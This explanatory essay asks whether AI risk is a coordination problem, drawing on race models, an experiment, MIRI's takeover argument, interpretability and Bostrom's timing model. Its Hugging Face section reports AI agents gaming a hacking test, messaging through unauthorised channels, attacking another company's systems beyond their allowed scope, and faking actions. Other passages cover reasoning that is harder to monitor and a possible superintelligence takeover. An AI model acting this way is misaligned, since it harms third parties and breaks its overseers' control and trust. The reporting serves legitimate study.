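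The paper acknowledges that reliable monitoring would help for a while, because a leader that knows its rival is years away can wait. But it predicts that near the end, a laggard that sees the leader is about to deploy will rush out an unsafe system first. It suggests sharing the prize as a remedy. In its example, the player that came second would need about 49 percent of the prize, a large share for the winner to give up, before both were as patient as a planner who counted both players' losses.

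### Desperate laggards and safety research that backfires

In the public-information version of *Racing to the Precipice*, a longer lead is always safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives the laggard more options, and this result no longer always holds. Two states compete to use a risky new technology, such as a weapon, and their knowledge grows by chance over time. In each period, a state can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers a state's payoff by e, which is always less than 1. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can use the technology without risk.

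Better safety research can make disaster more likely. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3, one state is ahead, and the weaker version carries a 5 percent risk of disaster each time a state uses it. If the most powerful version carries a risk above about 20 percent, both states can hold off, and they use only the weaker version if the laggard catches up. If researchers get that risk below about 17 percent, both states use the most powerful version they have, whatever their position. With the example's other settings, reducing the risk from 21 percent to 16 percent raises the chance that the race ends in disaster from about 4 percent to about 17 percent.

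When the technology became safer, the states used it more recklessly. Further improvements do help, because the states have no caution left to abandon. Safety improvements are also more likely to help when enmity is high, since bitter rivals would have used the dangerous version anyway. Stafford and colleagues suggest that safety researchers should sometimes finish a large improvement before sharing it, or make a less powerful version safer so that states will choose it instead. For AI, the danger would come from a method that made a system look safe enough to release but left much of the risk in place.

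Whether a laggard takes risks depends on how much it minds losing and whether its inferior technology could still win. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile or very far behind won't use the risky technology unless it catches up. A very hostile laggard that is only somewhat behind will use it anyway. In one example, doing so carries an 11 percent risk of disaster, whereas a laggard that catches up can get the same capability from a version it understands better, at a 1 percent risk. In that case, a close race is safer than one with a clear leader.

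So the models don't settle whether a country or company should generally try to stay far ahead. A big enough lead makes the laggard give up, but a smaller one may make it take desperate risks. In both *Racing to the Precipice* and the model of Stafford and colleagues, enmity between competitors often raises the risk and never lowers it.

### Five conditions for holding back

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* lists five conditions that make developers more likely to cooperate on safety:

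- They trust one another to cooperate.
- They all gain a lot if everyone does.
- A developer that cooperates alone doesn't lose much.
- A developer that cheats on the others doesn't gain much.
- They all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

Trust corresponds to the probability p in the opening section, and the other four conditions correspond to the payoffs in its tables.

The last condition is compatible with the suicide region because the two results are about different choices. In the suicide region, a worse disaster makes no difference to whether players race. Large shared losses can still encourage players to cooperate if cooperating makes those losses less likely, as it does when a rival might also hold back, but not if the rival will certainly go ahead. Fear of a disaster therefore does little good without some trust, although a small amount of trust can be enough if the fear is great.

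Strength in one condition can also make up for weakness in another. A developer that doubts its rivals may still agree to a restriction if complying alone would set it back only a few weeks. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The laggard then loses less by holding back, and the pact can sometimes last without an outside enforcer. The bargain is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and checks that they aren't building bombs.

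### People racing for money

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in this kind of race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted about nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

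Choosing Unsafe also earned a player more in each round. Two safe players got 1 unit each, and two unsafe players got 2 each. If only one was unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the other got 0.6. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the game. The probability of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, reaching 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, if every choice had been Unsafe.

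| Maximum risk of a setback | Share of unsafe choices after round one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 56.4% |

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before the experiment, and the results supported neither. They expected people to play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, and they expected appetite for risk to affect how often people chose Unsafe. The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing how the first players behaved. This group played less safely, but 67 of its 97 members were South African, compared with 24 of 105 in the 60 percent group. The difference in play was no longer statistically significant in regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk.

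The payoffs help explain why a maximum risk of 90 percent had so little effect. In a nine-round game between two players who always choose Safe, each gets 59 units. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize, and even in the 90 percent group the risk of a setback is only 10 percent, so the expected payoff is about 99 units. In all three groups, a player with a careful rival could expect to gain much more by being slightly less careful.

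The clearest pattern was imitation. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if their opponent had just chosen it. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is weaker. In the most detailed regression, being ahead was associated with fewer unsafe choices when both players had just been safe, but this result was barely significant, and it was not significant when players' opening moves were left out. Neither pattern was among the registered predictions, and the regressions can't show that one player's choice caused the other's.

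The experiment also can't test whether people ignore a catastrophe that would strike them whether they win or lose, because only a winner could suffer a setback. The players could not talk or make agreements, and could punish each other only by choosing Unsafe. Still, imitation can support restraint as well as recklessness. Players who copy each other can stay safe for a long time if they start that way, though a single unsafe choice can end it.

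### What the models take for granted

All of these models assume that being careful makes a developer slower or its product less powerful, which is only partly true. As *The Role of Cooperation* explains, a company that releases dangerous products can lose customers and its reputation, and may face lawsuits or stricter rules. Drug companies also gain from being first to market, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. According to the paper, the most plausible reason is that regulators, courts and customers have made unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. AI customers have a harder time judging what they buy. The models therefore apply best to precautions that customers can't see or don't value, such as a long delay to look for rare but catastrophic failures.

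In these models, the pressure to take risks also depends on winning being worth much more than coming second. In many industries, later entrants do better than pioneers because they can copy the pioneer's research and learn from its mistakes. If coming second in AI is nearly as good as coming first, enmity is low and the pressure mostly disappears. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a lead of 0.2 allows complete safety once enmity falls to 0.2.

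There may not be a finish line either. Developers might overtake one another for decades without anyone winning for good. They would still have a reason to hurry while the race was close, but losing a month would matter less, and they would have many chances to reward restraint or punish cheating. But a finish line becomes more plausible if AI can automate AI research, because a small lead might then grow too quickly for anyone to catch up.

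The assumption that matters most to whether AI risk is mainly a coordination problem is that anyone willing to slow down can achieve safety. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team with no rivals would choose complete safety (s = 1), and there would be no disaster. In *Strategic Preemption*, enough research time makes AGI almost certainly safe. Stafford and colleagues' main model includes a level of knowledge at which there is no risk, although they also tried a version without one and got largely similar results. All of the danger in *Racing to the Precipice* comes from rivalry because a careful team can make its AI completely safe. If the best any team could manage were s = 0.7, a team with no competitors and unlimited time would still have a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

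## The case from technical difficulty: nobody yet knows how to build it safely

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think that no one can yet achieve complete safety, even a team with no rivals. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth, however good the builder's intentions. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments respond soon and aggressively.

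### Training and unchosen goals

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but an AI model consists of billions of numbers that training adjusts a little at a time, in whatever direction improves the model's score on some set of tasks. Developers choose the tasks and the scoring, but they don't choose the internal machinery that training produces, and for the most part they can't read it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers grow these systems instead of crafting them.

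One model might score well in training because it aims to help its users, and another because it aims to score well. The two would look the same until they met a situation in which helping users would not earn the highest score. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and a taste for sugar helped by leading them to energy-rich food. Their descendants drink diet cola, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. It would have been hard to predict diet cola from what natural selection favoured, and they think it is just as hard to predict what a superintelligence would want from the scores used to train it.

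MIRI argues that an AI model would have goals because solving problems over a long period is essentially the same thing as pursuing a goal, and companies are trying hard to build systems that can do it. In *The Problem*, which Yudkowsky and Soares co-wrote, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) add that progress won't stop at human ability. Programs that play the board game Go took about a year to advance from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. A superintelligence with almost any long-term goal would do better with more resources and without people who could switch it off, so it would have a reason to take control even if it bore nobody ill will.

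In an essay that MIRI publishes, Yudkowsky calls alignment "lethally difficult." He would settle for a system that could do something decisive for humanity with less than an even chance of killing more than a billion people. He doesn't require perfect goals or mathematical proof, but he still doesn't think anyone knows how to build such a system.

### A careful project without rivals

Developers can test a system before releasing it, but they learn less from a test as the system gets better at working out what the testers want to see. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its new system is aligned, and runs a test that every aligned system passes. If the test catches 90 percent of misaligned systems, a pass raises the chance of alignment to 53 percent. If the system is clever enough that the test would catch a misaligned one only 10 percent of the time, a pass looks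 the same to the developer but raises the chance to just 11 percent.

Engineers usually learn from failures. Early aeroplanes crashed often, and designers used the wreckage to improve later ones. Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence is more like a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach after launch. At some point a system becomes able to take over if it tries, and methods that have worked only on weaker systems have to work on this one the first time.

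A commenter on *The Problem* objected that its argument relies on capabilities rising very fast. If they rise gradually, each model is only slightly stronger than the last, so safety methods need to extend only a little further each time, and the early failures should be small. Gradual progress would help, but at some point it would still lead from systems that can't take over to systems that can, and developers may not know where that point is.

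All of this applies even to a developer that has no competitors and cares only about safety. It could run more tests and abandon more designs, but it would still have to decide whether a system was safe to switch on. In the terms of *Racing to the Precipice*, Yudkowsky and Soares think the highest safety level anyone could reach today is close to zero. If it were 0.1, even the most reckless race could add only ten percentage points to a lone team's chance of causing a disaster. The lone team could also wait, or never build the system, but the claim is that it would probably fail if it went ahead with anything like today's knowledge.

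### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being asked to. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate on its premises for six days. Two worked for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

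OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave messages for one another on a shared internal server, although OpenAI had meant them to work in isolation. About 1,200 agents used the server this way, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

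Most of the attackers were trying to find out how OpenAI would score the test. They had worked out early how to get the right answers by cheating, but they expected a grader to read the record of their work and disqualify them. No such grader existed, so they could have gotten perfect scores by submitting the answers they already had.

The agents had been told to use only the specified flaw, and according to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical. Over 90 percent of the agents active on the board at its height joined in anyway. Some wrote in their reasoning that they wanted to help the "collective", and a few ruined their own chances of passing so that others could learn from the result. About 7 percent of the records the investigators examined contained faked actions, though all the fakes they found were small trials.

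OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is good evidence that developers don't choose what training produces. It reports that elaborate cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved in the incident, and that training then reinforced the cheating. Unauthorised communication between agents also increased. OpenAI wanted agents that could finish hard tasks, but the agents it trained kept going when they should have stopped.

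The incident also shows how quickly a repair can fail when nobody has understood the fault. Agents had used an earlier message board until their activity crashed the server on 4 July. OpenAI's security team rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the board, and the company restarted its tests on 7 July. Less than a day later, agents were passing messages again by a different route.

The incident is weaker evidence that a serious failure would be unrecoverable. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, and OpenAI began shutting down the tests on 19 July. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", which people can learn from. The agents were trying to pass a test, and Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

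Ordinary mismanagement was also part of the cause. A team at OpenAI had noticed message-board activity in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know what it meant. OpenAI had also deliberately reduced its safeguards to measure what the models could do. A more careful company might have avoided the incident. But The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens more cases, across all the major AI companies, of agents clearly violating their developers' or users' intentions, and mismanagement could explain that wider pattern only if careful companies were rare. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) included the incident in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, their account of the year since the book, and noted that the August findings were much worse than OpenAI's first announcements had implied.

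### Reading a model's mind

Wijk and colleagues could reconstruct the agents' motives because the agents wrote out much of their reasoning in words. But the records were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 percent of the agents in the incident. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

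Models' written reasoning may also become less useful for explaining what they do. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, people investigating a future incident could have plenty of records but still understand little about why the agents acted as they did.

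The alternative is to look inside the model. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers in a model are doing, and Anthropic's team spent years trying to explain a model completely by breaking it into understandable parts and showing how they interact. This has proved difficult. In December 2026, the team announced that it was concentrating on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Anthropic runs monitors on its own systems based on the team's tools for translating a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

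Some researchers are more hopeful. Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues that a model's individual neurons, the small units that make it up, are easier to understand than people had assumed. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises Goodfire's evidence. Most neurons seem to have one main job, and removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations raised a model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent. It isn't clear whether this holds for the leading companies' models, whose designs are secret. Even if researchers knew what each neuron does, they would still have to work out what billions of them do together.

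Alignment researchers have useful partial methods but none they would rely on completely. The team at Anthropic changed priorities partly to deal with misbehaviour that is already happening, so the change isn't an admission that the problem is hopeless. But it does mean one of the more direct ways to check a superintelligence's goals won't be ready soon.

### Amodei's case that the risk can be made small

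Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the chance of an AI disaster depends on what developers do, including how carefully they train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they are willing, or legally required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the comparison to rolling dice, where the odds are fixed. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", and adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

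Amodei has also objected to the pessimists' picture of a machine that single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. Models learn from a vast amount of human writing, and Anthropic's researchers find that they pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from it. Yudkowsky replies that the number of goals makes no difference. A superintelligence with a hundred goals would have as much use for the world's resources as one with a single goal, unless one of the hundred was human welfare, in a form that people would recognise. Amodei's point still has some force, because a model trained on human writing is more likely to have some concern for people than one with a random set of goals. But that concern might not survive further training and a large increase in power.

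The events of July fit Amodei's view in some ways. OpenAI could identify causes of the agents' failures, including tasks with no honest solution and rewards for cheating, and it could change both. Most technologies become safer this way. The pessimists also have no example of a superintelligence escaping, since nobody has built one.

But his argument depends on developers seeing the warning signs in time to hold a model back, and his own company's interpretability team worries that misbehaviour will become harder to see. As Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a careful company with a good safety culture may be enough if the technical problems are hard but within reach of Anthropic's approach, but if they are much harder, the outlook is grim for everyone, including Anthropic.

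### Why pessimists ask for a halt

MIRI wants governments to halt AI development, though someone who thinks the problem is technical might be expected to ask for more technical work. In 2021, Yudkowsky doubted that public fear of AI could delay its development by more than a couple of years, and asked what purpose the delay would serve if everyone died at the end of it. Four years later he was warning the public in a bestselling book, and Bensinger and colleagues ended their list of key claims by stating that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert catastrophe.

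Restraint reduces risk more when alignment is less likely to be solved in time. In the opening section's example, the risk was the chance that alignment is unsolved when it is needed, u, times the chance that somebody then goes ahead anyway, g. Suppose an agreement could lower g from 40 to 30 percent. The risk would fall from 38 to 28.5 percent if u is 95 percent, but only from 2 to 1.5 percent if u is 5 percent.

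A pessimist about alignment can consistently regard coordination as the binding constraint under the opening section's test, because in their view a lasting halt would remove most of the risk and no foreseeable amount of research would. Yudkowsky could put most of his effort into politics without changing his 2021 view of the technology, if he judged that a halt had become even slightly more likely than a breakthrough.

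The pessimists also need more demanding coordination. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but he wants developers to slow down. If careful developers can make their systems fairly safe, an agreement among the leading few would provide much of the benefit, and their systems could help defend against a reckless latecomer. If almost any superintelligence would be fatal, a single holdout could cause disaster even if everyone else kept the agreement. Technical difficulty therefore makes coordination more valuable and harder to achieve.

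### Unsafe designs would remain available

Even if somebody finds a way to build safe superintelligence, other people could still build the unsafe kind. The AI researcher Steve Byrnes made this argument in an old blog post about oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. Critics of oracles had said that companies would always prefer agents, which can act on their own and so get more done. If so, getting everyone to build only oracles would be a very hard coordination problem.

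Byrnes replied that every safe design has this drawback. A system that avoids side effects will achieve less than one that ignores them, and a system that waits for human approval will be slower than one that doesn't. However powerful safe AI becomes, someone will be tempted to try a more powerful design without the restrictions. At some point people have to stop relying on technical solutions and agree not to build certain things. He thought oracles would be the easiest place to stop, because inspectors might be able to check that an AI does nothing except put words on a screen.

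In 2022, Byrnes added a warning that the post contained errors and no longer reflected his thinking. Readers had found weaknesses in his preferred stopping point, an oracle. Busy people might carry out an oracle's advice without checking it, which would give it much of an agent's power, and nobody knew how to build a safe one. But the general argument doesn't depend on oracles. Safe designs are a subset of all possible designs, so the most powerful safe design can't be more powerful than the most powerful design overall.

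A safe system could be as powerful as an unsafe one, or close enough that nobody would bother to build the unsafe one. Safe systems might also help stop unsafe ones. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that somebody builds an unsafe system capable of ending civilisation. Over 50 years, the risk adds up to about 39 percent. If defenders with safe AI can stop nine out of ten such systems, it falls to about 5 percent. Technical work can therefore greatly reduce the risk even if unsafe designs remain available, provided that defence is easier than attack.

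Yudkowsky considered a stronger version of this defence in 2021, in which the first group to align a powerful AI uses it to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one. He expected it to fail because nobody knows how to align an AI strong enough to stop everyone else. It would also be coordination by force, with one group enforcing a rule the others had never accepted.

The physicist Michael Nielsen doubts that alignment is the right goal. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that the main danger is the power superintelligence would give people, including the power to create other dangerous technologies. An obedient system would provide that power too. He also thinks much alignment work speeds up the arrival of catastrophic capabilities because it makes AI more useful. If he is right, progress on alignment could increase the need for agreements about who may build what.

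Unsafe designs are a danger only if somebody chooses to build one. A system that kills its builder is useless to them, so anyone who accepted Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning would have a strong reason not to build it. Apart from the few who might want a catastrophe, the people likely to build one are those who think the reasoning is wrong or that their own design is an exception.

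## The case from beliefs: developers race because they think it is worth it

Two people can agree that AI carries a 10 percent risk of extinction and still disagree about whether to build it. In Jones's model, whether a planner accepts that risk depends on how much people who are already rich value extra consumption. If developers resemble a planner who would accept it, they may be continuing because they think the benefits justify the risk, in which case they wouldn't want an agreement to slow down.

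### A danger that developers share

*What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (Sharpe, 2025) gives the usual account of the race, in which everyone might privately think it madness but nobody wants to urge caution while others surge ahead. The researcher Matthew Barnett disputed this in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum. A factory's pollution can fall on other people, but AI engineers and investors would die in an extinction along with everyone else. Barnett thinks the main benefits, higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, would also reach nearly everyone. Developers therefore already face much of the tradeoff that society faces. If they choose to move fast, it is because they judge the risk low or the benefits large, and Barnett calls the resulting disagreement "epistemic, not game-theoretic."

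This is a better reply to the argument from incentives than it may seem. A developer takes too much risk only if its share of the benefit is larger than its share of the harm. Barnett's typical executive bears one 8.3-billionth of the harm and gets the same share of the benefit, like everybody else, and so wants the same level of risk as the rest of humanity.

But the people who build AI first also get wealth, power and fame. Suppose an executive puts the loss of their own life at 100 and their share of the general benefits at 5, so they would accept a risk of up to 5 percent. If the personal rewards are worth another 5 to them, they would accept up to 10 percent. That is twice what they should accept, but the company in the earlier example was off by a factor of 830. Barnett's picture is therefore fairly close for an executive who weighs their own life, but not for one who considers only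 the share price. In either case, sharing the danger doesn't remove the externality, because the executive still isn't counting the other 8.3 billion lives.

Sharpe replied to Barnett with an example in which two people agree on all the facts. Either can push a button that has a 10 percent chance of killing them both. If they survive, whoever pushed it gets $1 million. Each push raises the risk of the next one by 10 percentage points.

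Suppose each values their own life at $10 million. Pushing the button is worth $900,000 − $1,000,000 = −$100,000, so neither would push it if the other weren't there. But letting the other person push it is worth −$1 million, since that brings the same danger and no prize. Each should push first if they think the other is more than 10 percent likely to push. After the first push, neither wants to push again, because the risk has risen to 20 percent. They may still race to be first, even though they share the danger equally and agree about everything.

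If they split the million, a push is worth −$550,000 to each of them, whoever makes it, so neither gains by going first and the race disappears. Barnett's argument therefore holds only if developers share the benefits as well as the danger. Another participant in the discussion doubted that they would, because an AI company a few months behind might lose money on its sales while its rivals earned margins of 50 percent. The participant also noted that Elon Musk helped to fund OpenAI partly because he feared what Google's leaders would do with AGI. Barnett answered that Musk is unusual and that most technology executives want ordinary profits. But ordinary profits are enough to start a race if they go to whichever company is ahead.

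Barnett accepted that competition makes companies take more risk than they otherwise would. He doubted that it makes the overall pace of development much faster than is best for society, partly because export controls, tariffs and regulation slow development down. Politicians can take credit for such restrictions, while the slower progress hurts everyone.

### What waiting costs people now alive

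For anyone who shares Barnett's view, the harm from delay could be enormous. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and illness. At that rate, 83 million people die in about 16 months, about as many as would be expected to die from a 1 percent risk of extinction. If superintelligence could have prevented all of those deaths, a 16-month delay that removed a 1 percent risk of extinction would save no lives on balance.

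Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. With a probability x that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

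which holds for any x below about 97 percent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

A more realistic choice is how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let m₀ be the current yearly death rate of 1/40, m₁ the later rate of 1/1,400, and r the rate at which research reduces the danger of a launch. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, people should launch once the risk has fallen to

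(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

The average person has about a 2.5 percent chance of dying during each year of waiting, so waiting makes sense only while research is reducing risk at a comparable rate. The table gives the best delay according to this formula.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
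| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

The best delay is short when safety research is very fast, because the work is soon done, and often when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. Bostrom adds refinements, such as giving less weight to distant years, but the best delay stays modest in most cases. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. His rough advice is to move quickly towards AGI and then be prepared to pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely.

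These results depend on counting only people who are already alive. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) had found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity should. By the formula, if the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the average person should launch when it reaches 19 percent. If the aim is instead the survival of humanity, which faces a background extinction risk of, say, 0.1 percent a year, the launch should wait until the risk from AI reaches about 1 percent. Starting from a risk of 50 percent, that means waiting nearly 38 years instead of 9. Even a developer who shares the danger with everyone alive has no selfish reason to wait for the sake of future generations.

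People alive today don't have the same interests either. By the same formula, somebody with 15 years to live should accept a 38 percent risk, and somebody with 70 years to live only 11 percent. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and notes that old, sick and poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch. He thinks that giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the best delay further. But in *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström, who at 58 has less to lose than most, criticizes both Bostrom and Amodei and calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

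Bostrom does not base a policy recommendation on the calculations, and he lists many ways in which a pause could backfire. Replying to critics of the online version of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not endorse the paper's focus on existing people all things considered. The simple model shares a drawback with Jones's, which is that it treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97 percent of people. Still, a developer who expects superintelligence to cure ageing could sincerely favour speed at a level of risk that would horrify most people, even without any rivals.

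### Do companies ask for limits on everyone?

In the same exchange in May 2025, Barnett proposed a way to test his view. If AI companies wanted a slower pace but couldn't slow down alone without falling behind, they would lobby for measures that slowed everyone while moving as fast as they could in the meantime. Barnett knew of no such lobbying and inferred that the companies might not want a much slower pace even if all of them had to keep to it.

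The evidence has changed since then. On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The following week, OpenAI proposed an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported. In September, the heads of four leading developers called for a slower pace. At the start of December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for strict limits on the same day, according to VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026).

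The companies may have changed their minds about the risk. When Anthropic made its call, it disclosed that its model was writing more than 80 percent of its code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its successors without meaningful human oversight. But a developer that had been racing only because it liked the odds could respond to bad news by slowing down on its own. Huamani and Chan (2026) point out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the leading companies could in theory do this at any time, yet the companies' proposals depend on collaboration and, to some extent, on regulation. Barnett's test was meant to detect this kind of dependence, which favours the view that the companies have a coordination problem.

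The result isn't decisive, because making a public appeal is easier than sustained lobbying for a law that would hurt the company. Companies may also have other reasons to ask for rules. AP's *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) raised the question of what the companies stood to gain from their warnings. A leading company might welcome limits that made it harder for others to catch up, even if it thought the danger was small.

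### Why don't the leaders just agree?

Two months before Anthropic's call, the researcher Katja Grace (2026) asked in *An easy coordination problem?* what was stopping the alarmed leaders from making a deal. She names Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, all of whom say that AI poses a huge risk. If they talked and decided to pause together, she asks, would the pause really not happen? Would they fail to win over the other people they needed, or to work out how to monitor and enforce the agreement?

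They would also need China's leader, and Grace lists reasons this might be impossible: perhaps nobody has his phone number, he won't talk to them, he would build AI however dangerous it was to his own country, or they have nothing he wants. She clearly finds none of these convincing. The four are rich, powerful and clever, and one was on a world champion team at Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances. She doesn't think they are trying as hard as they could.

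A list of questions is a way to challenge people who call coordination impossible to say which step would fail, though it can't prove that an agreement is easy. Readers who replied to *An easy coordination problem* suggested several obstacles. One said that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis depend on others for their power and might lose it if they stopped making progress. Musk owns more of what he runs, but he too relies on investors who expect growth. Another reader added that chief executives control their companies less than they like people to think. If so, all four could want a pause and agree to one, but be unable to deliver it because of the incentives of investors, boards and employees.

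Other replies were about what the leaders believe. One reader imagined two companies that could share control of the future equally, or race with a 49 percent chance each of winning everything and a 2 percent chance of destroying the world. The reader thought they might prefer to race, although a company that values half of the future at half the value of the whole should prefer to share, but only by 50 to 49. If each thinks it has a 60 percent chance of winning, however, both will refuse to share, and at least one is wrong. The reader compared this to the overconfidence that has led countries into wars.

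A more cynical suggestion was that the leaders don't believe their own warnings, or are confused about them. Investors who hear that a product could destroy the world may conclude only that it is powerful. Another reader thought that no pause would happen until the people in charge were frightened by what they were building. The timing of the September appeals fits this, since they came two months after OpenAI revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

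The appeals also support Grace's suspicion that the leaders had more room to act than they had been using. But her essay mentions no head of state except China's. Huamani and Chan list opposition from President Trump among the obstacles to a slowdown, along with competition and the pursuit of profit.

### If institutions set the pace

Grace and Bostrom both treat the arrival of very capable AI as the event that matters. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of that transformation will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. For example, AI might greatly speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. They want people to ask how testing could become faster without becoming less safe. They think many AI chief executives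 and some of the industry's strongest critics wrongly assume that superintelligence would remove such obstacles, which is why those critics concentrate on slowing AI down.

Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, an agreement among a few developers is less important than it seems. They want society to become better at withstanding misuse and accidents, which they call resilience and consider the most neglected defence. Much of it doesn't require rivals to trust one another. A hospital that secures its computers is safer even if other hospitals do nothing. But some kinds, such as early detection of new diseases, are public goods that governments would still have to fund together.

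Slow institutions could also make delay less harmful. Suppose reforming drug testing will take ten years whatever happens, and superintelligence could arrive in five. Delaying superintelligence by three years would then lose few of the lives in Bostrom's calculation, because most of the new treatments would have had to wait for the reforms anyway.

The weak point of this general outlook is that AI's abilities could jump suddenly. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defended the outlook "unless and until" the trend breaks, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which build better ones in turn. Kapoor and colleagues take that possibility seriously and plan to repeat their tests of open-ended research regularly as models improve. In the first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written.

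Even without a jump, slow adoption limits only the harms that depend on adoption. Hugging Face, for example, had not chosen to let OpenAI's agents into its systems. A misaligned superintelligence wouldn't need to wait for hospitals and banks to reorganise around it.

### The least worried developer decides

Suppose a system is worth building only if the risk of disaster is below 5 percent, and the true risk is 10 percent. Five developers make honest estimates of 3, 6, 10, 14 and 17 percent. The average is correct, and four of the five hold back, but the developer that estimated 3 percent builds the system. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic member of a group decides for everyone because any member can act alone.

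The problem gets worse as the number of developers grows. If each developer has an independent 10 percent chance of mistaking a bad project for a good one, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 10 percent with one developer, 41 percent with five and 88 percent with twenty. Real developers read the same research and make some of the same mistakes, so the increase would be smaller. But one overly optimistic developer can also set off the kind of race described earlier.

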